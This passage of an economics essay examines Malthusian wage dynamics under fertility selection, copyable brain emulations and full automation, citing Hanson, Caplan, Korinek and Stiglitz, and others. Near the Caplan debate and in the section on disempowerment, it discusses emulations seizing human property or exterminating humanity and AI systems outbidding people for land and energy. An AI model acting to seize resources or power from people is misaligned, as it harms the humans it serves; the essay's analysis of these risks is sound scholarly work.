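Arenberg and colleagues also looked for groups whose fertility had not fallen. They compared how many children women had by age 30 in 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births. The number fell in all but two countries between women born in the early 1950s and those born in the late 1980s. It also fell in each of 16 groups within India, defined by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women have more children than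 other women, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

But these populations are large and open, and the evolutionary argument requires only one small group that keeps itself apart. The usual candidates are the Hutterites and the Amish, Christian communities that live largely apart from wider society, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. Hanson writes that groups such as the Amish and Haredim have been doubling every twenty years. That rate already accounts for people who leave, because they no longer count as members.

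The same growth rate gives a rough estimate of how many Amish children leave. A group that doubles every twenty years grows 2.4 times as large in a 25-year generation. If Amish women have six children each, three of them daughters, the group would triple each generation if every child stayed, so about 80% must be staying and 20% leaving. This estimate is based on round numbers, not a count of leavers, but it can be compared with the share who would have to leave for growth to stop.

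| Daughters per woman | Share who must leave for growth to stop |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 17% |

With three daughters per woman, the group could lose 60% of its children, three times the estimated 20%, and still grow. If families shrank to 1.2 daughters per woman, a 20% loss would make the group decline. Arenberg and colleagues' objection is therefore weak for the Amish today, but it would be much stronger if their families became that small.

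If the 400,000 Amish kept doubling every twenty years, they would outnumber today's world population in a little under 290 years. Hanson compares this with the early Christians, who in his account took over the Roman Empire by growing at that speed for three centuries. But several billion Amish couldn't live as a rural minority in a larger economy. They would have to run the hospitals, universities and power stations themselves. Almost everywhere else, people with the schooling and jobs this requires have had small families, and nobody knows whether Amish customs would survive such a change.

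### Decline before any return

Hanson now expects trouble long before such a takeover. He says in *Dreamtime Drift* that when he wrote his 2009 essay, he had noticed that culture was losing variety and selection pressure, but not that it was changing faster. He was comparing three eras, so he had also thought little about how things might change within the present one.

*Our Big Oops* develops this into a theory of "cultural drift". People copy most of their behaviour from others, and Hanson argues that copying keeps a society's customs useful only if there are many separate cultures, those with harmful customs die out or lose ground, and neither the customs nor the environment changes too quickly. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, all exposed to war, famine and disease, and its population doubled only about once in a thousand years. Since then,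 nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, and national elites have come to share a single set of norms. Cultures now hardly ever die out. Firms still compete, so technology and business methods keep improving, but customs that people can't easily change on their own may drift in harmful directions.

Hanson thinks that if present trends continue, the world's population and economy will soon peak and then decline, and innovation will halt. He told Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, that the halt in innovation follows from standard models of economic growth, in which new ideas come from people and a shrinking population produces fewer of them. Groups like the Amish would come to dominate within a few centuries, then grow rich and peaceful themselves, build a new worldwide culture, and start to drift too. In 2009 he had expected the dreamtime to give way to "slow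 stable adaptive eons", but he later allowed for several rich eras, each ending in decline.

Hanson also doubts that selection will soon raise fertility again. In *How Long Will Population Fall?* he finds it suspicious that selection would reverse the decline now, when it did not do so during the long declines of the Greek and Roman empires or the past few centuries of falling fertility. The ancient cases are weak evidence, because the Danish studies suggest that family size was barely heritable before the modern transition. The recent decline is better evidence. One of the two researchers behind Collins and Page's 2019 article replied that anyone offering a cultural explanation still has to show how culture can keep cancelling an effect that builds up with every generation.

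Much of the drift theory is conjecture. Low fertility clearly reduces the number of a culture's descendants, but Hanson offers no comparable measure for the other trends he lists, such as over-regulation and too much spending on education. A custom that is "maladaptive" in his sense, meaning that it leads to fewer descendants, can still make people's lives better.

His forecast of a shrinking population is much better supported. Geruso and Spears (2023) point out that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population, perhaps quickly once the decline began. This could do great damage, but it wouldn't return people to subsistence in the way Malthus described, because each person would have more land. More land per person is what raised English wages after the Black Death. If incomes fell, the cause would be lost knowledge or failing institutions rather than crowding.

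### How far humans are from subsistence

Even if selection raised fertility, incomes would take a long time to return to subsistence. In Collins and Page's forecast, North American women have 2.67 children by 2100, which implies population growth of about 0.8% a year. If crowding lowered income per head as much as in the farming valley with an exponent of 0.5, technology would only have to improve by 0.4% a year to keep incomes from falling.

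Suppose technology stopped improving when income was sixteen times subsistence. With the same exponent, the population would have to grow 256-fold, from eight billion to about two trillion, before income fell to subsistence. Even if the population doubled every twenty years, this would take 160 years, and it would begin only after the nearly three centuries that a small sect would need to replace everyone else.

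The case for a human return to subsistence within the next two centuries is therefore weak, because birth rates are falling almost everywhere, including in most of the populations where they are still high. A return is harder to rule out over a much longer period. Output can't grow at 3% a year forever, and a single group that kept having large families and retained most of its children could eventually grow until incomes fell back to subsistence. It would have to sustain this through centuries of wealth and contact with outsiders, without any government stopping it. Each generation would take twenty years or more to raise, and every child would be free to choose a different life from its parents.

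## What changes when workers can be copied

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that neuroscientists learn to scan a brain and model each of its cells on a computer without understanding how the whole brain works. The result would be an emulation, which Hanson first called an upload and later an em. Anyone who has one em can make another worker by copying it. The copy needs no childhood because it starts with all the skills and memories of the first.

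How fast ems multiplied would then depend on how fast factories could build computers, who would pay for them and what governments allowed.

### From one lawyer to a million

In Hanson's example, an investor offers to pay for a copy of an em who works as a contract lawyer. The lawyer would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. She might agree if she expected the copy to have a life worth living, which requires a lawyer's wages to cover some minimum standard of living. If wages were high enough, she might agree even if the copy had to borrow money to buy its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings.

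Every new copy competes with the existing lawyers and pushes their wage down a little. Even if most ems refuse to copy themselves, a handful who are willing and can't form a cartel are enough to drive the wage down, because any one of them can supply a whole market. They keep copying themselves until the wage is near the lowest that any capable one of them will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them are copies of one woman, and many of the earlier lawyers are out of work.

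In Hanson's account, workers can multiply until they are back at subsistence even if nobody wants that outcome. If a copy of a lawyer costs $5,000 a year to run and earns $7,000, whoever finances it gains $2,000, while all the other lawyers share the slight fall in wages.

Hanson concedes that few productive people today would agree to live at subsistence, so copying might seem likely to stop well before then. His answer is that lenders would search for the few who do agree, because they have the best chance of repaying their loans. Children may leave their parents' way of life, but an em's copy starts with exactly the values of the original, so hardly any of a clan's willingness to copy itself is lost along the way. (A clan is all the copies of one original human.)

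He also expected some delays. New workers learn most of a job from colleagues, which takes time. Trades that depend on originality may benefit less from a thousand copies of one mind than from a thousand different people. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers.

### The wage rule

Hanson described what would be left of wages in a Gizmodo interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Once people can build computers for ems quickly, he expects the wage for each type of job to fall to

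hardware and running cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + premium

The premium is the extra pay needed to get a second capable em to compete for that type of job. Without a rival, a single clan could charge much more. A second clan will pay for training only if it expects some gain even after its own arrival lowers the wage.

The figures in this example are invented. Hardware and electricity for one em cost $4,000 a year. Training a first-rate tax lawyer costs $2 million, and each trained copy works for ten years, so with a single copy the training costs $200,000 per year of work, ignoring interest. The premium is $800 a year.

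| Trained copies | Hardware and running | Share of training | Premium | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $200,000 | $800 | $204,800 |
| 100 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $800 | $6,800 |
| 10,000 | $4,000 | $20 | $800 | $4,820 |
| 1,000,000 | $4,000 | $0.20 | $800 | $4,800 |

Once there were fourteen copies, the wage would be too low for a human lawyer who needs $20,000 a year. If the cost of hardware and electricity then halved, the wage with 10,000 copies would drop from $4,820 to $2,820, and an em could still pay all its bills. The cost of keeping a labourer alive changed little in medieval England, but an em's subsistence cost falls with the price of computers, so its wage can keep falling for decades without dropping below what it needs.

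Workers with rare talent earn almost nothing extra under this rule. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson explains that even the most skilled ems can be as plentiful as any others, so wages differ mainly because training costs differ. He expects an em economy to employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours does, because lawyers would no longer cost much more.

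The bioethicist James Hughes called this future a "dismal, elitist utopia". In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson answered that he was forecasting low wages, not recommending them. He said the only way to keep uploads' wages far above the cost of creating them would be to prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing.

### Why wages would rise before they fall

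For two centuries machines have mostly made workers more valuable, which looks like evidence against all this. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a model in which the same machines first raise wages and later lower them. He writes output as

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

where A is technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including factories and education. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machines clever enough to replace them, U.

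At first such machines cost too much, so U is zero. The wage is then α·Y/H, which rises whenever output grows faster than the human population. Ordinary computers help raise it, because cheaper computing makes the people who use it more productive.

Meanwhile computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually a machine worker can earn enough to cover its own cost. Investors then buy machine workers until one more would only just pay for itself. From that point on the wage equals the yearly cost of owning a machine worker, which is

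(I + d)·P

Here P is the price of the computer, I is the interest rate and d is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. We include d because the owner also bears that loss in value. If I and d are steady, wages fall at the same rate as computer prices.

Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. He let the human population grow by 1.5% a year and technology improve by 1% a year, while computer prices halved every two years. He gives the growth of output, and the other figures in this table follow from his equations:

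| Yearly growth | Before machines replace workers | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.3% | 45% |
| Number of workers | 1.5% | 80% |
| Wage | +2.8% | −35% |

Output used to double every 16 years. It now doubles every 18 months because computers, which improve much faster than other technology, do the work that people did, and because investors can add machine workers as fast as they are needed. The growing number of machine workers also lowers wages. A fall of 35% a year, compounded continuously, halves them every two years. People's incomes needn't fall with wages if they own enough of the machines.

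The exact results depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. In one version, Hanson supposes that customers insist on a human for some services, perhaps for status, and that this work keeps a 5% share of output. Output then doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise along with it. In another version, technology improves with production experience. Reducing the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and reducing it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without end. The model is therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to its size.

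Hanson also worked out a version in which machines take over one type of job after another, starting where people have the least advantage. Each machine competes with the people in its own job and helps the people in all the others. The change can still be quick. In one of his examples, machines go from 25% to 75% of job types in four years. The economist Anton Korinek describes a similar sequence in his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, in which wages are likely to rise with automation up to some threshold and then collapse. If they are right, rising wages today are not evidence that wages will keep rising.

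The predicted timing has been less successful. Hanson cited his own projection from past growth, which put the median date for the world economy to start doubling every year or two at about 2025. That year passed without such a change.

### How fast technology would have to improve

In the farming model, with the crowding exponent a at 0.5, technology had to improve by more than 1.5% a year for human incomes to outpace the fastest possible population growth. If the number of copies can grow by 90% a year, technology would have to improve by more than 45% a year.

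With a = 0.5, income per worker rises only if technology's doubling time is less than twice the population's.

| | Humans at 3% a year | Copies at 90% a year | Copies that double monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population doubles in | 23 years | 9 months | 1 month |
| Technology must double within | 46 years | 18 months | 2 months |
| Time for a 256-fold increase in population | 185 years | 6 years | 8 months |

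The last row gives the time to return to subsistence from an income sixteen times as high, if technology stopped improving and the population kept growing at its fastest rate. In practice, population growth would slow as income fell. A k of 1 means that each doubling of a copy's income above its running cost adds 69 percentage points to yearly population growth. Half of a gain would then disappear in 1.4 years, compared with about 160 years with England's k. Nobody has measured k for software, but 1 is plausible if investors respond quickly to profits.

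The value a = 0.5 is also uncertain, since it comes from English farmland. Hanson's growth model happens to imply nearly the same figure, because in it 1% more machine workers lowers output per worker by about 0.46% once factories and other capital have adjusted. If machines could make nearly everything that other machines need, a might be only 0.1. Technology would then have to improve by more than 9% a year, and half of a gain would remain after about seven years.

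A replication rate of 90% a year is close to what chip factories achieve now. The research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is 92% a year as a continuous rate, the kind used in the formulas. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the existing stock of computing power grew even faster, tripling in 2025, a continuous rate of 110%.

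These figures measure chips, and the number of workers may not grow at the same rate. Developers also use chips to train new models, larger models need more chips per copy, and better software lets the same chip run more copies. Chip growth may not keep its current pace. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 at about sixfold and sees signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant. Five more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would bring chip sales to almost a hundred times today's level, and buyers would run out of money before then unless AI greatly increased what the rest of the economy produced.

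### Today's AI agents

Hanson expected emulations to come before AI designed by programmers to do human work. He told Gizmodo that veteran AI researchers typically reported getting 5% to 10% of the way to human abilities in twenty years, which implied that the rest would take centuries. AI has since advanced much faster than that, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

The order hardly matters for wages. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as it has chips for, and no copy needs to be raised or educated. The wage rule still works as a rule for prices. A customer of an AI company pays for chips and electricity, a share of the cost of training, and whatever profit margin competition allows.

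The story of the contract lawyer fits current AI agents less well, because they don't take out loans, turn down bad offers or decide whether to have copies made. Their owners keep the income and decide how many copies to run. Hanson's growth model allows for this, because its investors can either lend to independent machines or own them outright. If wages fall to the cost of running a copy, an owned agent has no surplus to lose, but a person who competes with it does.

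In the model, wages fall only once machines can do people's jobs more cheaply. An agent that drafts contracts but needs a lawyer to check them may raise the value of the lawyer's time, as earlier software did. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), thinks that automating intelligence could well speed up growth but that "weak links" are likely to slow the process. He points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. On this basis, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) predicts only a modest effect on growth over the next ten or twenty years.

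### Caplan's doubts about growth

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy that doubles about once a month, mainly because the number of ems does. Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, largely accepted the fall in wages. He called the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans, but wrote on Econlib that it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software. But in a longer review, also on Econlib, he called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim".

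Hanson had supported it with an estimate from manufacturing and a pattern in history. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. Historically, the economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people foraged, every thousand years when they farmed, and every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks.

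Caplan replied that there are hundreds of bottlenecks between a printer and a world economy, including zoning laws and scarce natural resources. If ems were bad at any crucial task, everyone would have to wait for slow humans to do it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present rate of growth. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that cleared away the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. In Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, Caplan insisted that faster growth runs into obstacles faster. He put the chance of the economy doubling every month at one in a million, even if ems existed.

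Caplan's argument is stronger than Hanson's, though his estimate of one in a million is far more confident than he can justify. Hanson bases his pattern on only two past jumps, and in his book he calls the resulting predictions "fantastic". A machine that prints its own parts also needs mines, power stations and permits.

But slower growth wouldn't stop wages from falling, because they fall whenever copies multiply faster than the demand for their work, whether over months or decades. The effect of a bottleneck on wages depends on which resource is scarce. If computers are scarce, fewer copies compete with human workers, whose wages fall less. The ems gain nothing, because any number of minds would compete for each computer and bid up its rent until their wages barely covered it. If computers are plentiful but copper is scarce, copper limits output per worker as land did in the farming valley.

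### Whether ems would be slaves

Caplan also expected ems to have much worse lives than Hanson described. He saw nothing to stop employers from copying only the most "robot-like", humble workaholics who never complain, or from threatening ems with pain or death. Free workers would quit if an employer hurt them, but an em might have nowhere to go.

Hanson replied that slaves have seldom been known for productive work. He argued that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour, and that ems are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with torture. Caplan objected that research on motivation deals mostly with people who can leave, and he gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly under threat of death.

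On Bet On It, Caplan adds an argument specific to copying. A slave-owner who can't tell what a slave is capable of will often set the quota too high and punish people who are doing their best, which wastes workers. With ems, an employer could run a few dozen copies with their lives at stake, see how much they achieve, and then demand the same from all the others.

After reading about the economics of slavery, Hanson reported in *The Future of Slavery* that he had found no support for Caplan's view. His review was hasty, and Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of its statements wrong and others disputable. Hanson had already given Gizmodo a better argument, that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence because the owner has to pay for the slave's upkeep anyway. In the invented example, owning a lawyer instead of hiring her would save at most the $800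 premium.

This works if owned and free ems do the same amount of work. If terror made ems work harder, as Caplan believes, owners would profit from it even at subsistence. One case of frightened physicists is weak evidence for this, but Hanson's evidence comes from people whom nobody could copy and test. Hanson also notes in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first volunteers would presumably want some assurance about their treatment, though it would protect them only as long as someone kept the promise.

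Much of the rest of the dispute also depends on whether ems would be like robots. Caplan audited five random pages of the book and declared it 80% wrong. Hanson counted 63% from Caplan's own list, and half of those were errors only if ems were literally robot-like.

Caplan also doubted Hanson's forecast that humans would survive as wealthy retirees. Ems would mostly think about a thousand times faster than people, so many generations of ems would pass in a single human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be around 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. After a debate that October, he wrote in a comment on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at no more than 30%.

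### Whether life at subsistence is worth living

Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to exist, even though they would work for at least half of their waking hours and earn barely enough to keep running. An em's main expense is the computer that runs its mind, and a beautiful virtual home adds little to that cost, so according to *The Age of Em* even the poorest would live without hunger, cold, illness or physical pain. Nearly everyone they knew would be just as poor, so poverty would carry less shame than it does in a rich country. Old ems could retire by running more slowly, since a mind at a hundredth of the speed costs about a hundredth as much.

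Long hours have precedents too. In his reply to Caplan, Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan retorted that no parent would be comforted to hear that their child would share the fate of most animals and most medieval peasants. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports survey evidence that people living in poverty don't romanticize it either. But those people often lack food and medicine, which ems wouldn't need, so we can learn little from their answers about a poor em in a comfortable virtual house.

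Many copies would have short lives. An em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much computer time per hour of work as one that works for eight hours and then ends. For this reason, Hanson expects most working ems to be temporary copies. He thinks they would think of ending as losing the memory of an afternoon, because an almost identical em would live on. Anyone who considers each copy a separate person will find this much harder to accept.

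Hanson's most general argument rests on consent. In the 1994 essay, an em makes a copy only if she thinks its life will be worth living, and the copy remembers having agreed. He compares her with parents who could be richer without children and have them anyway. He doesn't expect ems to become as poor as possible. Selection would favour whatever earns the most over the long run, and since some leisure makes people work better, ems would lose only the comforts that don't earn back their cost.

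Ems might all agree to exist, but this would be weaker evidence that their lives are good than it seems, because lenders would choose which minds to copy. If lenders chose people who would accept almost any life, as Hanson expects, then the agreement of even a billion ems would mainly reflect that choice. Many of those lives might still be good, but the ems' consent wouldn't establish it.

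## Who receives the surplus when workers earn only subsistence

An economy can be very rich while its workers earn only subsistence. In the formula from the farming valley, total output is

Y = A·X^a·L^(1−a)

where X is land and L is the number of workers. With a = 0.5, landowners collect half of the output as rent and workers share the other half. Take an invented country where a million people each earn $50,000 a year, and add 99 million machine workers that can do every job as well as a person. Land and technology stay the same.

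| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1 million | 100 million | × 100 |
| Output | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | × 10 |
| Yearly wage | $50,000 | $5,000 | ÷ 10 |
| Landowners' income | $50 billion | $500 billion | × 10 |

The newcomers share the same land, so a hundred times as many workers produce only ten times as much. If a machine costs $5,000 a year to run, it earns just enough to cover its subsistence, with no surplus.

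How a person fares depends on how much land she owns. If the million people own equal shares, each person's income rises from $100,000 a year to $505,000, even though her wage falls by 90%. Someone without land has to live on $5,000 a year. With these numbers, anyone who owns more than a tenth of an equal share has a higher income than before.

### Rich people and poor machines

In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan reports that he and Hanson, who disagreed about much else in the em economy, agreed that wages could fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike. Humans could still consume far more than subsistence because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots would have only their wages.

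Caplan's slogan for this is "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who expected human ingenuity to keep making people richer. Hanson said of the same future that the few humans who aren't robots might well stay rich, but that most creatures recognisably descended from us would live near subsistence. They differ mainly over whom to count. Caplan adds that if robots feel nothing, they don't really consume their wages, and then nobody in this future need be poor. It is harder to believe that ems would feel nothing, because they would be copies of human minds.

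### What sets the human wage

The wage in the invented country falls so far because machines are perfect substitutes for people, land earns half of all output and technology does not improve. Changing any of these assumptions can greatly change the result.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) model output as depending on equipment, instead of land, and on the total number of workers, human and machine. When one machine worker is added and the amount of equipment stays the same, output rises by that machine's wage. Labour also becomes slightly more plentiful, so all existing workers earn a little less, and the owners of equipment gain exactly what those workers lose.

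In the longer run, investors build more equipment. If equipment grows in proportion to the total workforce, each worker has as much of it as before and the wage returns to its old level. The human share of national income then shrinks towards zero, even though a human wage still buys what it used to. Korinek and Stiglitz cite research suggesting that equipment may take decades to catch up, so a temporary fall in wages could last for most of a career.

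The fall is permanent if production needs a fixed factor such as land. Workers can lose even when production doesn't depend on land, because they need somewhere to live. If rich owners bid up the price of housing in city centres, workers whose wages haven't changed have to move to the outskirts and commute for longer.

Matthew Barnett puts land into the model explicitly in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. His formula has the form

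Y = A·L^α·K^β·W^γ

where L is labour of both kinds, K is equipment and W is land. The exponents add up to one, and each is that input's share of income. If labour and equipment both grow N-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by N^(−γ). The result therefore depends heavily on γ, land's share of income.

| Land's share of income | Wage after a hundredfold expansion | Wage after a millionfold expansion |
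|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 5% | down 21% | down 50% |
| 50% | down 90% | down 99.9% |

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5%. At that share, a 26% improvement in technology would be enough to cancel the effect of a hundredfold expansion. Scarce land is therefore a weak reason to expect wages to collapse soon. But in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the share rises over time if other inputs are poor substitutes for land, and Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories have filled the world.

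Barnett thinks wages could keep rising for many years after AGI arrives, because machines would also speed up construction and invention. He expects them to fall later, when invention runs into physical limits and the number of machines keeps growing. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100 years. The model supports the direction of this forecast, but the odds are his own judgement.

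Human wages could stay below human subsistence. Malthus's model rules this out because starvation makes labor scarce, which pushes wages back up, but machines would do the work of anyone who starved. Pay could fall to the cost of running a machine, as in Hanson's wage rule for ems (brain emulations).

Even if machines are better than humans at every task, both sides gain when people do the work at which they are least bad and trade with the machines. Barnett accepts the reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage of this kind, but points out that it sets no minimum on their wages. Suppose the field that grows one person's food could instead hold computers that do the work of ten people. Ignoring the cost of the computers, their owner would pay up to ten people's wages to rent the field. If rent rises that high, a person who works full time can afford only a tenth of the food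 she needs.

A stronger reason for optimism is that people may never be perfectly replaceable. Patients may prefer a human nurse, for example. Suppose output is

Y = (√K + √L)²

where L is human labour and K is machinery that can produce everything without people, though people still add something to it. With one unit of each, output is 4 and the wage is 2. With 10,000 units of machinery, output is 10,201 and the wage is 101. The human share of income has dropped from 50% to 1%, yet the wage is fifty times higher.

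This formula treats all machinery as equally helpful to people, which may be wrong. If a robot factory returns 30% a year and a tractor for a human farmer returns 10%, investors will stop buying tractors. Wages can then fall even though land is plentiful and no machine is a perfect substitute for the farmer.

Human wages could rise or fall under full automation. A lasting collapse becomes likely if machines replace people almost perfectly and an important input stays scarce, unless technology improves fast enough to offset the scarcity. The case for a fall in labour's share of income is much stronger, so most people's incomes would depend heavily on what they own.

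### Owners who spend and owners who reinvest

Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, ranges from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from wealth and all wealth earned the same return, income would be as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75. The highest recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

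Even this may understate the problem, because poorer families tend to own things that an automated economy has little use for, such as ordinary houses. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes. Poor countries could be in a similar position. In recent decades they have grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment for workers who had too little of it. If machines can do the work, poor countries can no longer catch up this way.

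Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that if everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone will earn the same return and keep about the same share of the world's wealth. Trammell and Patel expect shares to become more unequal, because some owners save more than others and large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that small investors can't. Private firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

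Differences in saving have large effects over a century. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year. The Spenders live on half of their income and reinvest the rest, so their fortune grows by 5% a year. The Savers spend only a tenth of theirs, so their fortune grows by 9%. After a hundred years, the Spenders are about 130 times as rich as they were, and the Savers are 42 times as rich as the Spenders.

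How well off the Spenders are depends on what they want to buy. They are far better off than their great-grandparents if they want medicine or clothes, which automated factories can make more of. But to buy land, they have to bid against the Savers, and their share of total wealth has fallen from half to little more than 2%.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction for humanity as a whole, between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable, perhaps more so than today, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

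AI systems can only outbid people in this way if they control resources of their own, or if their owners let them pursue growth for its own sake. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that if AI agents owned property, people would be tempted to sell them land, because people may be less patient than the machines and because a machine that can earn more from an acre can also pay more for it. The human population could decline without starvation if many couples decided that they couldn't afford children at the going price of space and schooling.

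Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that it may be necessary to limit people's right to sell such holdings to AI. They call the result a human "reservation" in an economy that machines dominate. Because energy gets used up, people would also need permanent rights to a supply of it, or an income regularly adjusted to keep pace with prices. Owners would lose some freedom to sell, but without such limits one generation could sell what all later generations need.

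Millidge thinks hard competition produces kindness, but he doubts that ownership will protect people. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he argues that even if people owned everything at the start, they wouldn't by default remain a class living off the AI economy. A reader of the LessWrong version replied that a peaceful and gradual loss of share is much less troubling if AI agents deserve the future as much as human children do. The reader compares people to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who might have kept power for a few more decades by obstructing industry. This argument works only if the AI agents' lives have value, and it offers little comfort to anyone whose share becomes too small to live on.

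### Taxing the owners

In the invented country, the surplus goes to the landowners. Suppose a handful of people hold all the land. Raising every human worker's income from $5,000 back to $50,000 would cost $45 billion a year, which is 9% of the landowners' $500 billion. They would keep $455 billion, nine times what they had before the machines arrived.

Taxing most things discourages people from producing them, but taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, and the owners can't move it abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz use this kind of reasoning to argue that machines could leave everyone better off. Trammell and Patel accept the reasoning but object that such a tax can't raise more than natural resources earn, which is about 5% of income today.

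Each side is right about a different stage. A land tax raises the most when land is so scarce that rent takes a large share of income, which is also when crowding lowers wages the most. While land is cheap, crowding lowers wages only a little, and most of the income workers have lost goes to the owners of machines.

Machines are harder to tax. If growth comes from reinvesting what machines earn, a tax that discourages saving also slows growth. Owners can also build their next factory in another country. If an investor has equal holdings in two countries and one raises its tax, she can send all new investment to the other. Having twice as much there as in the first would take her about a decade at an interest rate of 5%, but only a year at 100%. The country that attracts the capital might then grow too large for the others to pressure.

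For this reason, Trammell and Patel think that only a progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, could keep inequality from becoming extreme. They would especially tax large inheritances, which would discourage saving less because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Brian Albrecht questions both the premise that labour's share will go to zero and the need for a global tax. He also notes that it is easy to lose track of who actually pays a tax. If a tax leads investors to build fewer factories, some of the cost falls on people who would have bought what those factories made.

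Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, recommend a tax-funded basic income for households if automation sends all national income to the owners of capital.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) think that governments will share the wealth widely. They write for Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They calculate that if output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They note that rich countries spent less than 10% of their output on social programmes in the early twentieth century and now spend 15% to 35%. They argue that the rich would already have blocked redistribution if they could.

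Their arithmetic is plausible, and even much smaller transfers would keep people fed. Redistribution should also become easier in one respect because, as Trammell and Patel note, a government will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work hard. The political forecast is more doubtful, because social spending grew while governments depended on their citizens' work.

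### Whether institutions would still protect people

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on institutions' dependence on people. Governments and markets serve people partly because of elections and consumer choice, but also because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this reliance on citizens made states more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that wants a willing army has a reason to grant political rights.

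If AI can do the work and the fighting, those reasons weaken. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies loses little by ignoring everyone else. The companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people and earn more. Firms or officials who insist on human workers fall behind those who don't. All of this can happen without an AI system plotting against anyone. Regimes have seized property and revoked rights before, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that those regimes still relied on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs.

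This mechanism would threaten ownership as well as welfare payments, since a title to land has value only if courts and police are willing to defend it. Barnett mentions expropriation and violent revolution as ways people could lose the investments he expects them to live on.

*Life after work* offers Qatar as a model, because migrants make up about 94% of the workforce while the small minority of citizens can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month. Qatar's income comes mainly from natural gas, so its government could manage with very little work from its citizens, yet it treats them generously. This is evidence against the idea that a state always abandons people whose labour it doesn't need. But the migrants, whose labour it does need, can't claim most of the benefits. Political standing evidently matters more in Qatar than usefulness, so the comparison is reassuring only if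 people keep their standing when AI does the work.

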